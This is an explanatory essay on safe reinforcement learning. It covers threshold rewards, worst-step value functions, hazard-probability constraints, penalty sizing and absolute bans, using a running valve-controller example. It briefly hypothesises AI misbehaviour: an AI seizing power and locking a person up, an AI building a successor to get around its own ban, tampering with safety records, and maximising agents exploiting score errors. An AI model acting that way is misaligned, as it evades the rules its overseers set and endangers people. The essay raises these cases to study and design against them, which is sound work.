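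score = min{ best r over the run, worst q over the run }

Here r is positive only in states where the agent has reached its goal, and q is positive only in states that are not hazardous. The score is therefore positive exactly when the agent reaches the goal and never enters a hazard, before or after.

### Learning to avoid the worst step

Standard reinforcement learning relies on a rule, called a Bellman equation, that links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow. For a sum of rewards, with s′ as the state that an action leads to, the rule is

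V(s) = r(s) + γ × max V(s′)

The maximum is over the agent's available actions. For the worst step, the addition becomes a minimum:

V(s) = min{ q(s), max V(s′) }

The value of a state is now the lower of two numbers, the points for the step that led to it and the highest value among the states that can come next. In the server example, suppose the agent can either delete the accounts for −5 points or archive them for 1. Working backwards, the summary has a value of 2, and clearing the cache has the lower of 4 and 2, which is 2. Deleting the accounts has a value of −5 and archiving them has a value of 1. After compressing the logs, the agent can choose to archive, so the value there is the lower of 3 and 1, which is 1. An agent that follows these values archives the accounts.

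For learning by repeated approximation, this rule has a technical flaw, because repeated updates need not shrink the errors in the estimates. A discounted version fixes that. Without the part about reaching a goal, the version that Sharpless and colleagues set out becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ) × q(s) + γ × min{ q(s), max V(s′) }

As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true one. At lower γ, the discounted value can fail to reflect a distant hazard. Suppose every step scores 1 until an unavoidable step that scores −5. At n steps before the hazard, the discounted value is 1 − 6γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, this is positive 18 or more steps before the hazard, even though every run from there ends in it. With γ at 0.99, it is positive only at 179 or more steps. Scoring a finished run avoids the problem because the lowest score can be read directly from the run.

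Combining a goal with a worst step also makes the best action depend on the past, even though r and q depend only on the current state. Sharpless and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its target only by crossing a traffic cone, which it should otherwise avoid. It should cross only if it has not yet reached the target, but its position alone does not show whether it has. They therefore add two numbers to the state, the best r so far and the worst q so far, and prove that no further information about the past would improve the best achievable score.

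They also split the problem in two. The agent first learns how safe it can remain from each state onwards, and then learns to reach the goal. The value of each arrival is capped at the safety the agent can still achieve from there. A simulated F-16 trained this way flew into its target airspace without crashing afterwards. Across a range of simulated control tasks, the method succeeded more often and more safely than methods that combine reward and penalty using an adjustable weight, and it needed little or no tuning. The proofs assume that each action has one definite result, so they do not directly cover random environments.

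### Preferences about the result and about the route

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a very capable AI would have preferences over whole histories or only over future states of the world. Preferences over future states alone have the same weakness as outcome rewards, because they ignore the steps taken unless those steps affect the resulting state.

Part of the dispute goes back to an argument about consistency. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, this person pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, ending up a cent poorer with the same slice. An agent that never wastes anything like this behaves as if it had assigned consistent numbers, or utilities,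 to the things it wants. Yudkowsky adds that the argument does not determine what the agent should want.

The customer wastes the cent only if they care about the pizza. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, counters with the example of a customer who makes the same swaps because they enjoy sending the waiter back and forth, so they get what they paid for. In *Foom and Doom 2* (2025), he argues that a superhuman AI will have some preferences about the distant future, because those make it effective, but that it can have other preferences as well.

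Byrnes illustrates the difference with an AI that wants a particular person to hold power. If it cares only about who has power in the end, its best plan may be to lock that person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible, and hand it over later. If it wants the person to keep power continuously, that plan fails at the first step. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) likewise argues that preferences over actions can provide useful safety properties, and that agents with such preferences can in theory be arbitrarily competitive.

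Readers of Byrnes's essay objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed that AIs would care only about the distant future, and Byrnes added a caveat. One of them also raised a more practical problem. A person who hates picking up insects may happily get someone else to do it, and an AI that objects only to committing murder itself might build a successor without that objection. Similarly, a ban on the controller's own valve settings would not stop it from having another program shut the vent. Byrnes replied that a preference for the world to keep some property at all times does carry over to successors. For the valves, the rule should therefore apply to the pressure in the vessel, no matter who sets the valves.

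This reply depends on choosing the right property, and the idea of preferences over histories gives no help with that choice. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour at all is optimal for some utility over histories. Take any policy and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

For any policy, we can define a reward that gives it 1 at every step and gives any other policy less. A robot that only twitches therefore perfectly maximises some utility, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

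Shah's construction shows, as intended, that consistency alone does not make an AI pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts the point about utilities but disputes the conclusion, arguing that consistency still creates pressure towards pursuing goals. Shah also observes that a small mistake in a utility over histories can be harmless, for instance if one history in which somebody stubs a toe gets a 1 instead of a 0. But if the history in which the vessel explodes gets a 1 by mistake, that single error is enough to permit the explosion.

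Being able to express a ban with this construction is no evidence that it is the right ban. Suppose someone fills in the valve machine the wrong way round, so that mismatched settings earn 1 and lead back to "ready", while matching settings earn −1 and lead to "failed". The new machine has the same four nodes, combines with the environment in the same way, and is just as easy for an agent to learn from. The threshold of 99 still separates two groups of runs, but every run that passes now has a mismatch in all 100 cycles.

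## The threshold argument, premise by premise

The inverted valve machine certifies the wrong runs because its hazardous sequences score above the threshold. For a passed threshold to show that a run was safe, that must never happen, and three other things must hold as well. Let S(τ) be the score that the designer's rule gives to the sequence τ. The premises are:

1. The record is complete, meaning that whether a run is hazardous depends only on what the scored sequence contains.
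2. Coverage holds, meaning that every hazardous sequence scores below θ.
3. The scoring program calculates S(τ) correctly.
4. The program scores the sequence that the agent actually carried out.

It follows that every run the program accepts is safe. Suppose a hazardous run passed. Its record is complete and belongs to that run, so the record is a hazardous sequence, and by coverage its score is below θ. But the program calculated the score correctly and got θ or more, which is a contradiction. If we take the record and the calculation for granted, the proof is one line:

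if every hazardous τ has S(τ) < θ, then no τ with S(τ) ≥ θ is hazardous

The proof holds however the agent chose its actions, and whether the score is a sum, the value of the worst step, or an entry in a table.

### How each premise can fail

For the two valves, let the score be 1 if both are open, 0.2 if both are shut and −100 if only one is open, with the threshold θ at 0. Both safe runs pass and both hazardous runs fail. In each row of this table, one premise is false and a hazardous run passes.

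| False premise | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | The controller opens both valves, but ice has blocked the pipe beyond the vent, and the record lists only valve settings | 1 |
| Coverage holds | The designer forgot the run with the feed shut and the vent open, and left its score at the default of 0 | 0 |
| The calculation is correct | The controller opens the feed and shuts the vent, but the program compares the vent with the feed setting from the previous run, when both were shut | 0.2 |
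| The scored sequence is the one carried out | The program scores a plan to open both valves, but the vent's motor then fails and the vent stays shut | 1 |

No score based only on valve settings can detect the blocked pipe, because the same settings can come from a safe run or a hazardous one. The designer has to record something else as well, such as vessel pressure. For the failed motor, the designer should score the valve positions that sensors measured during the run, not the ones the controller planned.

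The forgotten run passes only because the default score of 0 reaches the threshold. If θ were 0.1, both safe runs would still pass and any run missing from the table would fail. Forgetting a safe run would then lose some output, but forgetting a hazardous one would do no harm. This precaution works for a table of scores, but not for a rule that rewards output and subtracts a penalty for each listed hazard. Under such a rule, a run with an unlisted hazard can score as high as a safe run.

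A long period without trouble is weak evidence that the record is accurate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare two theories about a system's data. Under one, the data show harm whenever it has occurred; under the other, they show harm whenever the recording process registers it. The theories make identical predictions while the recording process works, so no amount of data from that period favours either. They suggest that a cautious system should keep considering both theories and count tampering with the record as a harm in itself. It could then try to avoid even the first instance.

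### Feasibility

The argument does not assume that any run can meet the threshold. If θ were 2, no valve run would pass, and every accepted run would be safe only because there would be none. With the scores above, exactly the two safe runs pass if θ is above −100 and at most 0.2. If θ is above 0.2 and at most 1, only the productive run passes.

The agent must also be able to find a sequence that passes. In a run of 100 valve cycles, 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences are safe. An agent that tried whole sequences at random would need about 10³⁰ attempts to find a safe one, whereas an agent that has learned to match the vent to the feed succeeds every time. The same threshold can therefore be feasible for one agent and practically impossible for another, but this doesn't affect whether an accepted run is safe.

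### Does coverage assume the conclusion?

Coverage is logically equivalent to the claim that every sequence scoring θ or more is safe, which is very nearly the conclusion. A critic could fairly object that the argument is circular.

The objection is logically correct, although the premises of any valid argument already contain its conclusion. The argument moves the difficulty of telling safe runs from hazardous ones into writing and checking the score. This is progress only if the score is easier to check than the agent's behaviour.

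This is much easier to show for the valves. A few lines of arithmetic on the reward machine were enough to show that no hazardous run of 100 cycles reaches the threshold of 99. The calculation has to be done only once, before any run, and it holds for every agent that might operate the valves.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, value the same kind of independence from the agent. They propose AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee does not depend on how developers produced the AI, which may be a neural network that nobody understands. They argue that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

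Checking can also be easier than doing. A program may use any method to find a factor of a large number, because the user can check the answer with one division. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to complex algorithms. Along with each answer, the algorithm produces evidence, called a witness, that the answer is correct. The user has to trust only a separate checker that examines the witness. This checker is usually much simpler than the algorithm. Alkassar and colleagues proved the checkers correct with existing software tools, although automatic tools usually could not have proved the algorithms' own code correct. *Provably safe systems* (2023) extends the idea to very capable AI, on the grounds that a proof is much harder to discover than to verify. A powerful AI could search for the proof, and people would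 need to understand only the specification and the program that checks proofs.

With a threshold, the record of the run takes the place of the witness, and the scoring program is the checker. The comparison is less encouraging about what gets checked, because somebody has to write the definition of a hazard, whereas mathematics already defines exactly when one number is a factor of another. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

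In the worst case, the score is just another language model's opinion of whether the run was safe, and the argument gains nothing. Coverage then means assuming that this model never approves a hazardous run, and showing that may be as hard as judging the runs directly.

### What counts as evidence for the premises

Listing the premises also helps to locate doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) argues the same for the documents that engineers write to justify confidence in a critical system. In many steps of these documents, the evidence supports the claim without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that doubts "have nowhere to hide".

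Their example resembles the threshold argument. To show that a testing process is sound, engineers must show that the test procedure and the means of judging each outcome are sound, and that the software they tested is the software in use. They also need evidence that nothing else could undermine the process. For the threshold, the proof provides that evidence by showing that the four premises are enough, so any doubt about an accepted run must be a doubt about one of the premises.

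Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a piece of evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. One popular measure, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true. The measure is 0 if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and 1 if the evidence would be impossible if the claim were false.

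Suppose a designer tests coverage for runs of ten valve cycles by scoring a random 1,000 of the 1,047,552 hazardous sequences, and all 1,000 score below θ. If coverage holds, this result was certain. If exactly one hazardous sequence passes, the result still had a probability of about 0.999, so the measure is only about 0.0005. If 1% of hazardous sequences pass, the result had a probability of about 0.00004, and the measure is almost 1. The test is therefore excellent evidence that false passes are not common, but almost no evidence that there are none. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to exact figures, and a rough judgement would be enough to show the test's weakness here.

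A score that covers every hazard in one plant may miss some in another. If engineers move the scoring program to the vessel where two chemicals explode on mixing, opening both valves still scores 1, so the program certifies a sequence that causes an explosion. The proof is still valid, but the coverage premise is now false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "interior doubt" for worries that logically valid reasoning is unsound in the context where people use it.

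Small doubts about the premises add up. A hazardous run can pass only if at least one premise fails. If each of the four premises has at most a 1% chance of failing on the next run, the chance that the run is both hazardous and accepted is at most 4%, even if the failures are related. Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation for long runs. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps justifies a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that confidence is about 37%.

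### Why a plain label would filter equally well

The proof does not depend on the size of the penalty. Replacing −100 with −0.01 or minus a billion would leave the same two valve runs above θ. The designer could even label each sequence "safe" or "unsafe" instead of scoring it, and accept the safe ones.

The scores also distinguish between accepted runs. Here, 1 and 0.2 indicate that the designer would rather have the plant make product than stand idle. But how far a hazardous run falls below the threshold matters only if someone averages the scores or trades them off against each other. Standard training does both, so an agent trained on the scores may behave very differently under a penalty of 0.01 than under a penalty of 100.

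### When the threshold applies to an average

A designer may want some assurance about a policy before using it, and may know only its expected score. Suppose that no run can score more than M, that every hazardous run scores −L or less, and that the policy produces a hazardous run with probability p. The expected score is highest if every safe run scores M and every hazardous run scores exactly −L, so

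E[S] ≤ (1 − p) × M + p × (−L) = M − p(M + L)

If the expected score is at least θ, then M − p(M + L) must be at least θ too. Rearranging gives

p ≤ (M − θ) / (M + L)

For the valves, M is 1 and L is 100. If the expected score is at least 0.9, the probability of a hazardous run is at most 0.1/101, or about 0.00099. At that limit, 10,000 runs would include about 9.9 hazardous ones on average.

A policy can reach this limit. Suppose a controller always tries to open both valves, but the vent sticks shut with probability 0.00099. The controller scores 0.9 on average, and over 10,000 independent runs it is almost certain to cause at least one hazard. Another controller that opens both valves in seven runs out of eight and shuts both in the eighth also averages 0.9, but it never causes a hazard.

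Meeting a threshold on an average therefore does not guarantee that any single run is safe. A θ of 0 rejects every hazardous valve run if the designer applies it to each run separately, but if the designer applies it to the average, it permits a hazard probability of up to 1/101, or about 99 expected hazards in 10,000 runs. The bound falls to zero only if θ equals M, which requires the policy to score the maximum with probability 1, so the controller could never let the plant stand idle.

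The bound also uses the true expected score, which designers usually have to estimate. With a hazard probability of 0.00099, 1,000 test runs have a 37% chance of containing no hazard. If both valves were open in all of those runs, the measured average would be 1, although the true average is 0.9.

### Reaching a target instead of maximising

A threshold treats all accepted sequences alike, whereas training that maximises the score favours the highest-scoring sequence. The difference matters most when the score contains a mistake. Suppose valve runs have ten cycles, safe runs score at most 10, and an error gives one hazardous sequence a score of 50. The threshold accepts that sequence along with 1,024 safe ones. An agent that picked an accepted sequence at random would choose the hazardous one about once in 1,025 runs, while an agent that successfully maximised the score would choose it every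 time.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification to have an upper limit for a related reason. Once a system fully satisfies such a specification, it is under no further pressure to optimise. A threshold reward has such a limit because a run that passes the threshold cannot score any higher.

A threshold does not stop an agent from maximising, since the highest-scoring sequence also passes. Researchers at SatisfIA, a project on AI agents that do not maximise, raise this objection to agents that aim only for an expected total of at least some amount. They work from the hypothesis that nobody should allow a very general AI to maximise any function of the world's state or trajectory. They instead give their agents an aspiration, which in the simplest case is an exact value for the expected total.

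The basic method needs a model of the environment. Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action. The aspiration is feasible if it lies between these two totals for the starting state. The agent then chooses one action that would bring it to the aspiration or below and another that would bring it to the aspiration or above. It picks between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration. After seeing the result, it adjusts its aspiration for the new state and repeats. If the model is correct and the original aspiration was feasible, the expected total provably equals the aspiration.

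*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. An agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The aspiration is then a region of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost, and the expected totals must fall inside it. The proof covers finite environments in which the agent can never return to a state it has left.

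Many more policies fulfil an aspiration than maximise a score, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among those that fulfil it. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total less variable, that resemble a trusted default policy, or that avoid situations where a malfunction could cause disorder in the environment. They advise against taking any of these criteria to an extreme, because that would bring back the problems of maximising. Choosing partly at random is itself a precaution, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

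Aspirations about averages have the same weakness as thresholds on averages. SatisfIA's own example is an agent that must restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. A crude method could satisfy the goal in expectation by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The actual algorithms are designed to avoid such extremes, but the guarantee about the expected total does not rule them out.

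The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the valves. A controller can achieve an expected score of 0.6 by opening both valves half the time and shutting both the other half, or by always trying to open both, which causes a hazard in about 0.4% of runs. Dima and colleagues' method can exclude the second policy by treating the hazard as a separate quantity that equals 1 if a hazard occurs and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of a hazard, so the aspiration can require that the plant makes product with probability at least α and has a hazard with probability at most β.

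### Limits on the probability of a hazard

Replacing a threshold on the average score with an explicit limit on hazard probability can reverse which controller passes. Suppose a controller shuts both valves in a quarter of its runs, opens both in the rest and never causes a hazard. It averages 0.8, so it fails a threshold of 0.9. The controller with the sticking vent passes that threshold because its extra output makes up for its hazards. If the designer instead requires a hazard probability of at most 0.0005, the safe controller passes and the one with the sticking vent fails.

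Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare several ways of stating such requirements. In each, the agent maximises expected reward among the policies that meet a safety condition. The condition may limit the expected total of some safety cost, or the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. A stricter version requires the safety cost to stay within its limit with probability 1, and it is the only one of these that resembles a threshold every run must pass.

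The expected number of unsafe steps is easier for training methods to handle than the probability of a hazard, and the two are related:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

This holds because any run that goes wrong has at least one unsafe step, so keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.001 also keeps the hazard probability below 0.001. The reverse is not true. If one run in 1,000 goes wrong and stays unsafe for 50 steps, the hazard probability is 0.001 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05.

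*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a limit on cumulative cost as more lenient than a limit on the probability of a hazard. That is true if the cumulative limit is generous, since an average of five unsafe steps per run allows a hazard in every run. But a cumulative limit low enough to guarantee the desired hazard probability can be stricter than necessary. The paper proves that limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

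In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on expected cost that enforces a limit on hazard probability. For a run of n steps and a permitted hazard probability δ, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/n and each safe step costs −δ/n, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total cost is zero or less, the hazard probability is at most δ.

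Discounting weakens this guarantee because later hazards count for less. With 100 steps, a δ of 1% and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula guarantees only a hazard probability of at most about 1.7%. The designer can compensate with a stricter limit. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless found that discounting, together with a smoother version of the cost, worked better in practice. Their training method produced a drone controller that flew between waypoints without collisions, although the implementation did not meet all the assumptions of their proofs.

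If a run ends at its first failure, and the cost is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) uses this case. It also lets the permitted risk rise with the expected reward, but by less and less as the reward grows. In its example, an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa may go closer to obstacles for a valuable sample but not for a trivial one. A threshold on the average score also permits more risk for more reward, but at a fixed rate.

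Ayton and Williams enforce the limit by testing sequences one at a time. If every failure-free sequence that a policy can produce passes their test, the policy stays within its permitted probability of failure. The planning program can therefore discard an action as soon as it leads to a sequence that fails the test, without working out the rest of the policy. The test also rejects some acceptable policies, so the program doesn't always find the best one, but on smaller problems the average loss was only a few per cent. The program handled a problem with more than ten trillion states in three minutes. Passing the test doesn't certify a sequence as safe in advance, because the same actions could lead to a failure next time.

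A limit on the probability of harm from each action is much weaker than the same limit on a whole run. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing harm, give a 93% chance of harm overall. To keep the overall chance at 10%, each action could have only about a 0.4% chance of causing harm.

They tested such limits in a simple game. The agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. A guardrail blocked every action whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a limit of 10%, though it allowed almost none when the limit was low enough.

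The guardrail didn't have access to the true probabilities, so it had to use many theories of how the rewards worked. One version used the highest risk that any sufficiently plausible theory assigned to an action. When Bengio and colleagues set the plausibility standard very low, this version blocked almost every action. There were few explosions, but the agent earned very little reward.

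## How large the penalty must be

If a designer scores whole sequences from a table, any penalty that puts dangerous sequences below the threshold is enough. If the score is a sum over steps, the penalty must also be larger than the total reward the other steps can give.

### Penalties in a sum

Suppose a run has 20 steps, one of them hazardous. Every other step earns at most 1 point, the hazardous step costs P points, and θ is 5. The best hazardous run earns 19 points before the penalty, so coverage requires

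19 − P < 5

and P must exceed 14. With a penalty of 10, an agent could take the hazardous step, do everything else perfectly and pass with 9.

For a run of T steps, P must exceed T − 1 − θ. With θ = 5 and 200 steps, P must exceed 194, and if runs can have any length, no fixed penalty is enough. The designer could instead let θ rise with the length. With a threshold of T − 6, P only has to exceed 5, but every safe run that loses more than 6 points also fails.

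Discounting increases the required penalty because it shrinks a late penalty more than the earlier rewards. With γ = 0.9, a penalty at step 20 counts for only 13.5% of its size, while the other 19 steps can earn 8.65 points. P must then exceed 27.

A much smaller penalty may deter an agent that maximises its score, because such an agent considers only the points it can still gain or lose, not those it has already earned. If avoiding the hazardous step never lowers the score by more than 1 point, a penalty of 2 is enough. But a less competent agent that takes the step anyway can still score 17 and pass.

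Coverage means that every hazardous run scores below θ. If the threshold is also feasible, meaning that some safe run reaches θ, then the highest-scoring run is safe. In a predictable environment, an agent that finds that run will never take a hazardous step.

### Deterring an agent that maximises its return

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate the penalty for an agent that maximises its discounted return over an endless run. An engineer lists the unsafe states, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. The engineer does not have to list the irrecoverable states, from which a violation is unavoidable, such as a car going too fast to stop in time.

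The proof assumes that each action has one definite result, and that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps whatever the agent does. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and loses C points at every step. Let ordinary steps earn at least m and at most M points. An unsafe action can then earn at most M for H steps, followed by −C forever, which comes to

[M(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

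A safe action leaves the agent able to avoid violations forever, so it is worth at least

m / (1 − γ)

The safe action is certain to be worth more if

C > (M − m) / γᴴ − M

The required penalty depends on the range of rewards, the discount factor and the delay before the violation, but not on how long the agent has already been running. If ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1, the formula gives these values:

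| Steps before the violation | Discount factor | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 151 | 15,120 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 0.649 | 649 |

The last column converts the endless series of losses into a single penalty at the moment of violation. With γ at 0.99, an agent's total discounted reward can never exceed 100 points, but deterring a violation 500 steps away takes a single penalty of more than 15,000, because a point 500 steps away counts for only 0.0066 now. An agent with a higher γ needs a far smaller penalty.

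The agent also has to foresee the violation. Thomas and colleagues therefore extend the proof to an agent with an imperfect model, which predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always includes the true next state, and the agent assumes the worst state in the set, its estimates are never too high. The action with the highest estimated value is then safe, provided that value is at least m/(1 − γ). In unfamiliar situations the set may have to be so wide that no action meets this condition, and the theorem then no longer guarantees safety.

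The experiments used four simulated robots that earned reward for moving forward. For three of them a violation meant falling over, and for the fourth it meant touching the ground with its head. The agent learned several models of its own movement, used them to predict ten steps ahead, and recalculated the penalty C from the rewards it had seen so far. The discount factor was 0.99.

Compared with four safe-learning methods that used no such model, the agent earned similar or better returns with far fewer violations. In a separate test with fixed values of C, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning. The results do not test the theorem directly, because the agent averaged its models' predictions instead of assuming the worst. Thomas and colleagues found that assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

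An appendix sketches a version for random environments, where an action counts as safe if the best policy available afterwards has a probability below p of ever reaching a violation. An unsafe action must lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The penalty formula requires qγᴴ to be larger than p. But q cannot exceed p, a limit also stated in the appendix, so no penalty meets the requirement. For example, if p is 5%, an action with a 4.9% risk is safe and one with a 5.1% risk is unsafe, but a modest reward can make the unsafe action more attractive under any penalty that still lets the agent take the safe one.

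### Why a larger penalty can leave the best policy unchanged

In a predictable environment, a very large penalty need not distort behaviour unrelated to the hazard, as Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions*. They assume that once an agent leaves the set of states from which it can avoid failure forever, it fails within some fixed time. There is then a finite penalty p* such that, for any larger penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever failure is avoidable. Each of these policies also earns as much reward as any policy that never fails. Raising the penalty further does not change the reward of an agent that never fails, because it never incurs the penalty.

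In one of their examples, a robot drives along a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest at no cost. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling, then breaks and pays the penalty. A reward t units of time away counts for e^(−t/τ) of its size, so a larger τ means a more far-sighted robot. If the fall takes time F, the penalty must exceed

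p* = τ(2 − e^(−5/τ)) × e^(F/τ) − τ

With τ at 1, a fall that takes 1 unit of time requires a penalty of about 4.4, but one that takes 5 units requires about 295. Greater foresight lowers the required penalty only up to a point. With F at 1, p* falls from about 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.4 at τ = 1, then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10, because a far-sighted robot gives more weight to the penalty but also to the long drive to the far end.

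Massiani and colleagues conclude that designers should penalise the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. If designers penalise the robot when it crosses the edge instead of when it hits the ground, and τ is 1, a penalty of 2 is enough however long the fall takes. By the same reasoning, they should penalise the valve controller for the mismatched setting instead of the explosion that eventually follows.

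The size of the penalty also depends on the ordinary rewards. In another example, a satellite must stay within a range of altitudes. If it earns points only for holding its target position, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 point whenever it is near the right altitude, regardless of speed, the penalty must be about 111, because a satellite that is bound to crash can still earn points on the way. If it instead loses points for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty must be about 136, because some safe manoeuvres lose so many points that crashing would score higher under a smaller penalty.

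The theorem covers a complete ban on failure but not a limited risk of it. Suppose a risky action earns 1 point at the next step and causes failure, which costs p points one step later, while the alternative earns nothing. The designer wants the agent to take the risky action 10% of the time. With the discount factor at 0.1, the gain from taking it with probability x is

0.1x(1 − 0.1p)

The agent does best by always taking the risk if p is below 10, and by never taking it if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it is equally good, so nothing steers the agent towards 10%. Penalties alone are therefore a poor way to impose the limits on hazard probability described in the previous section.

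Massiani and colleagues also warn that the proof does not apply to neural networks that approximate the value of each state. In such a network, a very low value for a hazardous state can affect the estimates for safe states nearby. Very large penalties can also cause numerical problems and discourage exploration, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

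### When the agent cannot rule out failure

In many environments, even the most careful agent sometimes fails. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending. The paper looks for a penalty that produces such a policy whatever the task rewards are, assuming that runs end in either a goal or an unsafe state and that rewards are not discounted.

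Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest average time that a run can take to end, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end. The controllability K measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. For each pair of policies, they take the largest difference in that chance from any state, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. It is 1 if actions have definite results and approaches 0 as chance takes over. With ordinary rewards between m and M, the penalty must exceed

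(M − m) × D / K

and the reward in an unsafe state must also be lower than m.

In the paper's example, each ordinary move costs 1 point. The agent can reach an unsafe state in one move or the goal in two. If actions always work, D is 2 and K is 1, so the penalty must exceed 2. Otherwise the agent would choose the unsafe state to save a move. If each action instead has a 40% chance of sending the agent the wrong way, K falls to 0.2 and the formula gives 10.

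The formula gives a penalty large enough for every task in the environment, but a designer who knows the task rewards can often use a smaller one. In the 40% case, heading for the goal already scores better once the penalty exceeds about 2.7. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that any penalty below the formula's makes the best-scoring policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards, is therefore too strong.

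Calculating D and K directly would require information about every policy, so the agent estimates the penalty as it learns. It sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values it has assigned to any state so far. This sets K to 1, as if the environment were predictable. The estimate can still grow, because accidents lower the agent's values and widen the difference.

In a small grid with a patch of lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random, small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty struck a good balance between safety and learning speed. In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach goals without touching any hazard. Three standard methods, two of them designed to limit unsafe behavior, earned high returns but often collided with hazards. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions but also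 lowered returns.

The approach covers only unsafe states that end the run. It also treats all such states as equally bad, so it gives an agent no reason to break a vase rather than hit a child.

### Infinite penalties and absolute bans

With any finite penalty, a large enough reward makes breaking the rule worthwhile. An infinite penalty avoids this but makes expected scores useless, because an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation would have an expected score of minus infinity, the same as an action certain to cause one. Treating a violation as infinitely bad is better understood as the philosophical position that some acts are wrong no matter how much good they would do.

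Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, defends building such bans into AI systems. He first argues that an AI that wants to do something terrible probably has the wrong goals. Suppose we think there is one chance in a million that we would ever want an AI to kill millions of people, and one chance in a hundred that it has the wrong goals. If it decides to kill them, wrong goals are about 10,000 times more likely to be the explanation than a case where we would want the killing. A ban should therefore improve its behaviour even if, in principle, the killing could be justified.

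The second argument concerns an AI that understands its goal correctly but takes it too far. Suppose the resources that keep a hundred people happy could instead support a million artificial beings, each ten times happier. An AI that maximises wellbeing would favour replacing the people, and a finite penalty for killing them would only raise the number of beings needed to justify it. Barrington thinks it would be a mistake to prevent this by teaching the AI that humans are worth more than any number of such beings, because a capable AI may discover that this is false or draw strange conclusions from it. Under a ban, the AI can believe that the replacement would be an improvement and still refuse to carry it out.

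The main objection is that almost any act, even driving to the supermarket, carries a small chance of killing someone. The agent can do practically nothing if the ban covers every act with any chance of a violation, but it may take enormous risks if the ban covers only acts that are certain to cause one. The ban therefore seems to need a cut-off, such as a 1% chance of a violation.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pressed this objection in 2006, and a cut-off brings a problem of its own. Suppose an agent considers two independent acts, each with a 0.6% chance of killing someone. Each is below the cut-off, so the agent may do either. But the chance that at least one of them kills someone is

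1 − 0.994² ≈ 1.2%

which is above the cut-off. The rule permits each act and forbids the pair.

One reply is to apply the cut-off to the whole plan instead of to each act, so that the agent may do either act but not both. This works when the agent plans both acts in advance, but it does not settle what the agent should do if the second opportunity is unexpected.

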